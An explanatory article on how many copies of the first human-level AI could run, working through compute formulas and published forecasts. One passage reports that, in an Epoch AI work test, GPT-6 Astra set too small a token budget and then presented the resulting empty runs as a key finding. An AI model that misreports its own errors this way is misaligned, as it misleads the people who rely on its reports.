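# How many human-level AI systems might exist at first, and where they would run

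## What is being counted, and what sets the number?

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly any task a human professional can do at a computer. Its initial population is the amount of work, measured in human workers, that copies of the first such system could do at once when it is ready. Once a developer has one copy, running another takes only chips and electricity, so the population depends on how many chips the developer can use and how many it takes to do the work of one person.

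The economic effect of human-level AI would depend on how many systems there were. The United States had about 135 million full-time workers in 2024. A hundred million AI systems, each as productive as an average worker, would be like expanding that workforce by about three-quarters, while a hundred systems would hardly show up in the statistics.

### Training, running and the units of computing

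Today's leading AI systems are large language models, programs that read and write text, computer code and commands to other software. They handle text in small pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. What a model can do depends on its weights, a long list of numbers. Training is the one-off computation that produces the weights. The developer runs huge quantities of text and practice tasks through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. Running the finished model to do work is called inference, or serving. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run many copies of the model at once.

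Engineers measure both kinds of computation in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations such as a multiplication, and chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A language model performs roughly two operations per token for each weight it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights per token performs about 200 billion operations to produce each one. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so it could do the arithmetic for one of those tokens in about one five-thousandth of a second. Training takes far more computation. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A single H100 running at full speed would need more than six centuries to perform that many.

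Chips differ in power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100 chip. *Our latest work*, the publications page of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, reports that the chipmaker Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per TPU. The unit is useful but a little crude here, because running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips pass data to one another. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

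### The basic formula

The whole calculation is one division:

**initial population = computing available for running the system ÷ computing needed per human-equivalent**

A human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one person's working output, however many copies produce it.

Suppose a developer finishes the first human-level system and has 100,000 H100-equivalents to run it, and each human-equivalent needs one of them. The initial population would be 100,000. With ten times as many chips, it would be a million. If the number of chips stayed the same but the system needed ten times as much computing time for each task, it would be 10,000. With both changes, it would be 100,000 again.

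Suppose a forecaster knows each term only to within a factor of ten in either direction, which is realistic for a machine that does not exist yet. The population could then be anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million, and no single assumption behind either extreme looks unreasonable. This partly explains why published forecasts range from a handful of systems to hundreds of millions.

Each term also depends on a choice. "Available" computing might be the chips that trained the model, everything the developer owns and rents, or every AI chip in the world. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page of summaries of the institute's research, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Counting all chips instead of those three companies' chips would multiply the answer by three to five, without any new information about AI. The lower term depends on which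 of several competing rules is used to convert chip time into a person's work.

### Four different things to count

People who ask how many AI systems there will be may have any of four quantities in mind.

The smallest counts are of **trained models** and of **developers** that have one. These counts can differ because one company may offer several models at once. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's customers could choose between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Either count could be one when the first human-level system is ready, and either could stay small for a good while. These are the counts that matter for the question of who controls the technology.

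A **copy**, or instance, is one running session of a trained model, working separately from other sessions of the same model. A single set of weights loaded onto a group of chips can serve many sessions at the same time, so the word "copy" is slightly misleading because it suggests a duplicate of the file. One model can therefore have an enormous number of copies.

**Human-equivalents** measure output, so their number can be far higher or lower than the number of copies. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, those at or near the highest current capability. Stewart (2026) reports in the institute's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the upper bound rises to nearly 2 billion if the agents run on cheap models instead. The same hardware can run more than ten times as many copies because each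 is less capable. Both figures are counts of copies, and converting them to human-equivalents requires an estimate of how much work each copy does.

A copy that works at ten times human speed shows why output is the better thing to count. It is one copy but ten human-equivalents, so if it occupies twenty chips, the figure to put into the formula is two chips per human-equivalent. However, one fast copy is not interchangeable with ten ordinary ones. When each step of a research project depends on the one before, the fast copy can finish in a month what would take a person ten months, and no team of ordinary copies can match it. Speed helps very little in jobs that consist mostly of waiting for a laboratory or a client.

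Running copies faster also uses capacity that could have run more copies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's customers can make Fable 5.2 run 2.5 times faster by paying $80 per million output tokens instead of $40. A fast copy produces 2.5 times as many tokens per hour at twice the price per token, so it costs five times as much per hour. The same money would pay for five ordinary copies, which together would produce twice as much as the fast one. If prices reflect the computing used, a developer that ran every copy fast would have a fifth as many copies, and half as many human-equivalents, as it would at ordinary speed.

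In the other case, thousands of copies cooperate as what everyone calls one system. Small versions already exist. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes telling Fable 5.2 to rebuild a hard literature course from 1941 as a website. The model had some agents critique every word and others check claims against the sources. If 5,000 copies worked together in this way and did the work of 1,000 people, the count could be one system, 5,000 copies or 1,000 human-equivalents, and each human-equivalent would need the computing of five copies. Perhaps only the team would pass as human-level, and no single copy would.

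Doubling such a team would not necessarily double its output, either. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised by Epoch AI, that even millions of virtual researchers may hit a cap on progress, because someone or something has to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. So the number of human-equivalents per copy is not fixed, and depends partly on how many other copies are working on the same job.

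### "Human-level" is a blurred line

AI systems improve unevenly across tasks, so there may be no single day "when the first human-level system is ready." Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top overall score and a record 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also uneven. It came first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) still calls it bad at software engineering.

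AI systems are weaker still at original research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which recent frontier models tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

Whether a system with that profile counts as human-level depends on the wording of the definition. Mollick's definition requires an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that can be done on a computer. It excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs, because computer work is only one part of them. By that fairly generous test, Mollick judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI. From one prompt, and with no public instructions, it worked out how to turn a small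 keyboard with light-up keys into a games console and wrote six games for it. The literature website would have taken people months, but the first version was accurate and joyless. The model could fix such faults within minutes when they were pointed out, but it did not notice them by itself. A definition that required this standard at nearly any task, rather than most, would put the model much further from human level.

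Epoch AI has applied the stricter question to its own jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch work tasks. None of the six met the institute's employee standard, not even the two at the top of the capabilities index. Six days earlier, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had announced that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index.

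The October round of the same exercise, which used slightly older models, shows most clearly what the standard requires. In that round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch marked the output by the criteria it would use for an employee's work, and full marks would mean that the institute could safely hand the task over.

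The leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have earned the easier points and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the pieces if a person had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who did that would need supervision, and any count of human-equivalents would have to subtract the supervisor's hours.

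The test is narrow and demanding. It covers eleven tasks at one research institute, and few new employees have to get everything right the first time without feedback. It also leaves out work the models can already do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are therefore harder than the job as a whole. Still, the result is the best illustration available of the gap between counting copies and counting workers. By the employee standard, there were no human-level systems in November 2026, even though a great many copies of these models were at work.

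The chart task suggests that AI will probably cross the line piecemeal. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in a single occupation, AI research, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. After the first task on such a list reaches 5 but before the last one does, people will start to say that human-level AI has arrived, though not all at the same time. Better tests may not settle the matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the evaluation group METR, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

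The definition of "human-level" affects the formula's result. Computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, so if two forecasters date the first human-level system a year apart only because they define it differently, the later forecast starts with 2.6 times as much capacity. The later system may also need more computing for each human-equivalent, because it has to meet a stricter definition. A forecast of the initial population is therefore hard to interpret without its definition and date.

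Writers on this subject disagree about whether there would at first be a few human-level systems, thousands or hundreds of millions. They also disagree about how many places could run them. Some argue that early systems will need so much computing that they can exist only in a few large data centres, which a government could watch or switch off. But if a system can run on a modest number of chips, anybody with the weights and those chips could run one.

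## Why can the computers that train a model run so many copies of it?

The developer of the first human-level system must have had enough chips to train it. Some forecasters estimate the number of copies by assuming that the developer stops training and uses those chips to run copies instead. For models like today's, dividing the chips' total computing power by the amount one copy needs gives hundreds of thousands or millions of copies.

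### From training cost to number of copies

The calculation needs the amount of computation it takes to train a model and the amount it takes to run one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives both for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each active parameter, which is a weight the model uses to produce that token, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token.

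Training takes more operations per token than running the model. For each token of training text, the model makes a prediction, which takes 2N operations as before. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about 4N more. The total is about 6N per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations.

If training lasts T seconds, the cluster performs 6ND/T operations a second. When the same chips produce text at 2N operations per token, their output is

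**tokens per second = (6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T**

The size of the model cancels out. A model with ten times as many parameters costs ten times as much to run, but training it on the same text in the same time also took a cluster ten times as fast. If each copy works at r tokens per second, the cluster can run

**copies = 3D ÷ (T × r)**

During training, the cluster processed D tokens, each requiring three times as much computation as running the model on one token, so in the same time it could process 3D tokens by running the model. One copy working at ten tokens a second processes about 100 million tokens in four months, while a large model is trained on 10 trillion tokens or more. The number of copies is large because a model learns from far more text than one copy could produce during the training period.

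### Davidson's figure for GPT-4

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to GPT-4 in 2023 in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He took an outside estimate that training used 3 × 10^25 operations and assumed it lasted four months, so the cluster performed about 3 × 10^18 operations a second. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so Davidson inferred it from Chinchilla scaling, a rule for balancing model size against training text, and got about 10^12 operations per token. The cluster could therefore process 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

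His figures imply a model with about 500 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, since 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25. With those 10 trillion tokens and four months, the short formula gives 290,000 copies, which matches his answer after rounding. With the lower estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4's training, his method gives about 230,000.

The figure of ten tokens a second comes from Davidson's definition of an expert-level AI system, not from a measurement. Davidson counts a system as expert-level if each token it processes is worth a tenth of a second of a human expert's thought, so ten tokens a second match one expert. GPT-4 did not meet that standard, so the 300,000 copies are not equivalent to 300,000 human experts. Davidson also notes that the cluster did not have enough memory to store a separate set of weights for each copy, but copies can share a set.

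### Why the count grows with each generation

Davidson then looked ahead to GPT-5 and GPT-6, which did not yet exist. He assumed that each would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the model before it. Each generation would then take a hundred times as much computing to train, but each copy would take only ten times as much to run. The formula gives about 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, in line with his "millions" and "tens of millions". The increase comes entirely from the extra data, because the extra parameters raise the computing needed for training and for running each copy by the same factor.

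Chinchilla scaling is the reason to expect data and parameters to grow together. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any increase in computing should go into making the model larger. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models on different amounts of text and found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion.

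The researchers tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same computing budget as an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb. By the formula above, a cluster that could train either model in the same time could run nearly five times as many copies of Chinchilla as of Gopher.

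The equal split comes from the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the model's prediction error, and E is the part of it that no model could remove. The other two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that α and β are almost equal, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant as the compute budget grows.

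The evidence for equal growth in parameters and tokens is better than the evidence for 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, lists other groups that also found roughly equal growth, but one of them found that fewer tokens per parameter are best when the text is of higher quality. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the 20 as calibrated against real training runs rather than derived cleanly from the fitted equation. Davidson was also extrapolating, because training Chinchilla took only about a fiftieth of the computing he assumed for GPT-4.

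With 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20 and the training budget C is 6ND = 0.3D². The amount of text grows with the square root of the training budget and, for a run of fixed length, so does the number of copies, so a hundred times as much computing gives ten times as many copies. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using only 1.8 times as much text for a tenfold larger budget, which would give about 3.2 times as many copies for a hundredfold larger one.

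Developers have since moved away from the 20-to-1 Chinchilla rule, mostly towards more data. The rule minimises the cost of training but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends, because each token the model generates will then be cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in openly released models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that models released around 2025 had about 20 times the ratio the rule recommends.

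The table applies the formula to five models in Epoch AI's data and to GPT-4, using the figures Davidson inferred for it. Every row assumes four months of training and ten tokens a second per copy, so the last column varies only with the amount of training text.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 40,000 |
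| GPT-4 (2023), Davidson's inference | 500 billion | 10 trillion | 20 | 290,000 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 430,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 450,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 420,000 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 440,000 |

The last four models differ more than twelvefold in active parameters, but their copy counts are almost the same because their developers all trained them on about 15 trillion tokens. Training Kimi K2 in four months would take a cluster about a thirteenth the size of the one Llama 3.1 405B would need, and running each copy would also take about a thirteenth of the computing power.

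If the training budget is fixed instead, a developer can run more copies by training with a higher ratio of data to parameters. At 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, the number of training tokens rises by the square root of 20, or about 4.5. With GPT-4's training budget, OpenAI would then have had enough hardware to run about 1.3 million copies of a smaller model. That model would have been less capable than the best one that could be trained on the same budget, so a developer would need a larger budget to reach human-level performance this way.

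### The compute overhang argument

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024), a LessWrong post, reaches a similar result from serving speeds. A compute overhang, in this sense, means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone first develops the software for one. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, says that people now use the word less often in this sense, but that the idea matters because a single training run could produce a capability nobody had before, and anyone with the weights could then run many copies of the model.

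Meta trained Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s, and devrandom estimated that one H100 running that model produces about 2,000 tokens a second. The cluster could therefore run 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second each, or 4.8 million at Davidson's figure of ten tokens a second.

The serving speed of 2,000 tokens a second is plausible, since it is 28% of the roughly 7,000 that an H100 doing 10^15 operations a second could in theory produce from a model of this size. The choice of model does more to raise the estimated number of copies. At the same 28% of its maximum speed, the cluster could have trained the 70-billion-parameter model in about eleven days. A footnote to the post mentions that Meta was also training a model of about 400 billion parameters at the time. The same chips could run only about 200,000 copies of that larger model at 40 tokens a second.

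devrandom assumed that the ratio between training and running costs would hold for a human-level model. One reader replied that a model with ten times the parameters and the same data would cost ten times as much to train and ten times as much to run, so the ratio would indeed hold. The reader added that developers normally use more data for larger models, which would increase the number of copies. This is the cancellation of N again, and the reply is correct as far as arithmetic goes. (Memory for each copy's working context can be a tighter limit than arithmetic, which is a separate problem.)

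A human-level system might learn from a very different amount of data, though. By the post's estimate, a person takes in about 6 × 10^15 bits through the senses in 20 years, mostly by sight, while Llama 3's training text contains about 2 × 10^14 bits. On that comparison, human-level learning does not need drastically less data than current models use. But this depends heavily on counting raw visual input, most of which has little to do with office work.

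devrandom concedes that a new approach with smaller training clusters would shrink the overhang. The formula shows by how much. If a new kind of system could learn everything it needed from one billion tokens over four months, at the same relative costs, its training cluster could run only about 30 copies at ten tokens a second. The developer might own plenty of other chips, but the training cluster would no longer guarantee a large population.

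### How far the assumptions hold

**Training length.** If the same total computing is spread over a longer training run, the cluster can be smaller, so it can run fewer copies. Epoch AI finds that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because chips and methods improve in the meantime. If GPT-4's training had taken nine months instead of four, with the same total computing, the number of copies would fall from 290,000 to about 130,000.

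If r counts only the tokens a copy writes, the formula leaves out the computation needed for reading. A copy also reads instructions, documents and program output, and each new token it reads takes about 2N operations, as each written token does. If it reads eight tokens for each one it writes, it needs nine times as much computation per written token, and Davidson's 300,000 copies become about 33,000. However, Davidson says GPT-4 "processes" ten tokens a second, so the ten could include reading. In that case the count would stay at 300,000, but each copy would write only about one token a second.

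Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion total parameters. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million, a fortieth as many.

The extra tokens explain only a fourteenfold fall. Much of the rest comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, and the 2N rule leaves it out. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because they mostly used texts of 1,024 tokens. By their formula, attention is a small part of the compute only when the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token, is well above a twelfth of the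 text's length. That threshold was about 85 for their texts and is about 10,700 for a text of 128,000 tokens. The 2N rule can therefore greatly underestimate the compute needed by agents that work through long documents.

**Chip utilisation.** Chips often do less useful arithmetic per second when they run a model than when they train it, but the derivation also assumes that the two rates are equal. During training, the chips can work on many tokens of a text at once. When the model runs, it writes one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch its weights from memory at every step. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips achieve 15–35% of their maximum speed in the main stage of training. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes 5–30% for serving.

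Pairing the extremes of those ranges would cut Davidson's count to a seventh or double it. The lower figure is probably too low, because the serving percentages are shares of a higher maximum speed than in training. Developers can run a model with less precise numbers than they usually train it with, and chips process those faster.

A developer could run far more copies if it also used its chips outside the training cluster. Denain and Wu report that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. If all of that went to a single four-month run, the run would have used about 30% of the research chips while it lasted, so all the research chips together could run about three times as many copies as the formula gives. OpenAI also has chips for serving its users, which Epoch AI estimates made up about 44% of its computing in 2025. With those included,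 it could run about six times as many copies as the formula gives.

This is an upper limit for the company's own chips, because reaching it would mean stopping all research and cutting off every existing customer. A company that kept doing research and serving customers would free only the training cluster, and perhaps not even that if the next training run was ready to start.

**Reinforcement learning.** Developers now also train models by having them attempt tasks and strengthening whatever worked. This adds to the training computing without adding parameters, so 6ND no longer covers the whole cost. A more general version of the formula uses the total training computing, C:

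**copies = C ÷ (2N × T × r)**

If reinforcement learning doubles C, a developer that wants to finish in the same time needs a cluster twice as fast, which can later run twice as many copies. If the developer instead trains for twice as long on the same cluster, the number of copies stays the same. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach only 5–20% of their maximum speed during reinforcement learning, because much of the work is running the model, so it needs more chips than other training would for the same amount of arithmetic. The extra copies may not mean more human-equivalents, since models trained this way often write much more before they answer.

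### GPT-5 as a test

GPT-5, released in 2025, did not follow the growth that Davidson assumed. Tenfold growth from Davidson's figure for GPT-4 would have given it 5 trillion parameters, but Epoch AI estimates that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. GPT-5 also broke an earlier pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that previous GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, which for GPT-5 would have meant about 10^27 operations in the main stage of training.

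Even so, OpenAI could run more copies than Davidson projected. From estimates of OpenAI's hardware and its users' activity, Epoch AI put GPT-5's output at around 19 trillion tokens a day in about September 2025. At ten tokens a second each, that is 22 million copies, compared with the 3 million that Davidson's assumptions imply. Epoch AI's figure covers the chips that OpenAI uses to serve customers, while Davidson's covers only a training cluster. The comparison supports his view that a developer would be able to run millions of copies, but not his explanation, because OpenAI relied on a model that took much less compute to run than he expected and on a large fleet of chips for serving customers.

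## How many human-level systems have forecasters expected at first?

Most forecasters who have published a figure expect the first human-level system to do the work of between a few million and a few hundred million people. The lowest figure is fewer than 8,000 copies, from a calculation for 2030, and the highest is 3 trillion, from a 2023 illustration. Nearly all of these figures come from applying the basic formula to different inputs.

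### Forecasts that start from the brain

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, published an early and influential estimate in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for a year each. In a footnote, he assumed that training takes 10^30 operations and that running a copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, which is equivalent to running 317 million copies for one year. That number of copies is about 6% of the world's working-age population.

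A cluster that took a year to perform 10^30 operations could run 317 million copies at once, and one that took 100 days could run 1.2 billion.

Karnofsky based his inputs on *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second, and she expected a transformative model to need ten times as much, or 10^16. Karnofsky used 10^14, which his footnote describes as about a tenth of her central estimate. That is a tenth of her estimate for the brain, but a hundredth of her estimate for the AI system. Replacing his figure with 10^16 and keeping his training budget lowers the result from 317 million copies to about 3 million.

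Karnofsky also wrote that Cotra's central assumptions would make the number higher. He is right over most of her range, because her estimates of training computation are also higher. Her medians run from 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. If each copy needs 10^16 operations a second, any training run above 10^32 operations gives more copies than Karnofsky's figure.

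Her formula for training has a simple structure:

**training computing = operations per second of running × seconds of experience in training**

Dividing the training compute by the compute needed to run the model for one second cancels out the model's size, as it does for language models, and leaves only the number of seconds of experience. Karnofsky's inputs therefore describe a system that learns from about 317 million years of experience, and whose developer then has enough compute to run it for 317 million years of work.

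The figure of 3 trillion comes from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). He supposed that training takes 10^36 operations, that running a copy takes 10^16 operations a second, and that the world's computers perform 10^37 operations in the year the system is ready. If a tenth of those went to copies doing software research, about 3 trillion copies could work all year. The arithmetic is correct, but no forecast includes nearly that much hardware. An H100 at full speed performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so 10^37 would take more than 300 trillion of them.

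*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's summary of the report, gives 10^36 as his median requirement for training with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms would reduce the real requirement, so a developer would need far fewer chips. Davidson also considered a requirement of 10^31, for which the same arithmetic gives 32 million copies. He used the example to argue that a developer with so much spare computing could make up for a weaker model by running it for longer, not to forecast how many copies would exist.

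Davidson's report distinguishes between AI that can perform a task and AI that can automate it, which also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. He allows that the first system able to do a valuable job may be very expensive to run. He considers AI to have clearly exceeded humanity's combined thinking once the world can run 10 billion human-level copies, and he places that milestone later than the first human-level system.

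### Forecasts that start from language models

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast in *Situational Awareness* that AI companies would be able to run "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" once they had human-level AI, which he expected by 2027. He thought the systems would run at ten or more times human speed soon afterwards. He equated a person's inner monologue with 100 tokens a minute, so 100 million people would produce about 14 trillion tokens a day.

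OpenAI had probably passed that volume by September 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, 19 trillion tokens a day, would equal the output of about 130 million people at Aschenbrenner's rate, but GPT-5 did not do the work of 130 million professionals. Aschenbrenner's forecast of how much text the chips could produce has held up well. His worker count also depends on each AI token being worth as much as a human's, which is still untested.

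Aschenbrenner assumed that the cost per token of the best models would stay roughly flat, whereas Davidson had projected that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each cost ten times as much to run as the model before. Aschenbrenner pointed out that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release. He also argued from Chinchilla scaling, under which a hundredfold increase in effective training compute makes a model ten times larger. He credited about half of that increase (on a logarithmic scale), or a factor of ten, to better algorithms. If these also make the model ten times cheaper to run, the cost per token stays the same. He conceded that algorithmic improvements in training often, but not always, make models cheaper to run.

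In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, given the clusters projected for about 2027, with each copy working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Taken literally, even one million copies at those speeds would be equivalent to 10 to 100 million people working at normal speed.

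Amodei's speed range can be checked against writing speed. He noted that current models write a page in about 20 seconds. If a page has 500 words, that is 25 words a second, about 29 times the average typing speed of 52 words a minute.

Amodei's "millions" of copies is a little harder to reach. If the largest training run of 2027 takes about 4 × 10^27 operations, as a projection from Epoch AI's research suggests, the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter gives about 115 trillion tokens. By the formula in the previous section, a cluster that finished such a run in four months could run about one million copies at the writing speed Amodei assumes. Reaching "millions" would require a somewhat higher ratio of data to parameters, and developers have been moving towards higher ratios.

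### AI 2027's forecast from chip supply

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, although their median dates were later. The numbers behind the story are in a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which counts chips directly instead of inferring their number from a training run.

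Dean projected that the world's AI chips would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The leading company would have about 15 million in the last quarter of 2027 and would use 6% of them, roughly a million, to run AI researchers. He kept the share that low because research also needs chips for experiments, which would take 35%, and additional AI researchers would mostly have waited for those chips. Dean called this split a best guess and was more confident about the chip totals.

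The supplement gives two different forecasts for late 2027. Its summary gives about 1 million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed, with Dean's estimate of human thinking speed being 10 words a second. Its detailed table gives 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human speed. Multiplying copies by speed yields 50 million human-equivalents for the summary and 19 million for the table.

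The copies are superintelligent by that point, so neither number is an initial population. The first quarter of 2027, when the company has AI that outperforms human programmers, is closer to the start. Dean's table gives 300,000 copies then, running at 230 tokens a second on 400,000 H100-equivalents, which comes to about 5 million human-equivalents. These copies would still fall short of human level in some kinds of work, so the scenario's initial population in the sense used here is probably between 5 million and 50 million, counting only copies on the chips set aside for research. If the company used all its computing power to run copies, the number would be about 17 times higher.

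Dean also worked out how much output a company would lose by running copies faster. He imagined 1,000 specialised chips, together equal to 100,000 H100s, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Running fewer copies makes each one 30 times faster but cuts total output to a fifteenth, because each fetch of the weights from memory serves far fewer copies.

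### Five methods for 2030

The most systematic attempt so far to forecast the initial number of human-level systems is a November 2024 post written for a course by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety. It focuses on a world where AI reaches human level and then stops improving for a while, perhaps because governments pause development, a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips, or current methods stop working at about that level. The initial number would matter for years in such a world, whereas rapid progress would soon make it out of date.

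The writers estimated the available computing by extrapolating from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. They assumed that the largest training run of 2030 takes about 2 × 10^29 operations over 100 days, which requires a cluster as fast as 22 million H100s at full speed. They used four rates to represent one person's work, from 1.16 tokens a second (average typing speed) to 13.3 (Davidson's ten words a second). Unless stated otherwise, the results below use the highest rate, which gives the fewest copies.

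The lowest estimate, 7,800 copies, assumes that the ratio between the computing needed to train a model and the computing needed to run it for one token stays the same as for GPT-3. That ratio is three times the number of training tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on only about 300 billion. Using the 2030 computing budget on so little text would mean building a model with 110 quadrillion parameters, which no sensible developer would do. The writers called this their least appealing method. With GPT-4's figures, it gives between 52,000 and 520,000 copies, depending on how many of GPT-4's parameters are active.

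The highest result, 6.1 billion copies by 2030, uses Aschenbrenner's assumption of flat costs. It starts from an estimate that OpenAI was serving about 9 million tokens a second in 2024, enough for 675,000 copies of GPT-4, and multiplies the number of copies by the growth in training runs, about 9,000-fold by 2030. For 2025 the method gave 7.8 million copies. Assuming the same speed per copy, Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's output works out at 16.5 million copies, so the method's estimate was too low in its first year.

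**The brain.** If a copy needs 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate for the brain, the 2030 cluster could run 22 million.

Given its memory limits, an H100 can generate about 256 tokens a second with GPT-4. The writers assumed that a 2030 model would be 100 times larger and run at a hundredth of that speed, and that its developer would have 102 million H100-equivalents. This gives about 20 million copies, or 65 million if future chips use their memory better. Epoch AI estimated that 20 million to 400 million chips would be available for training in 2030. Using that range, the estimate of 20 million copies would become 4 million to 77 million.

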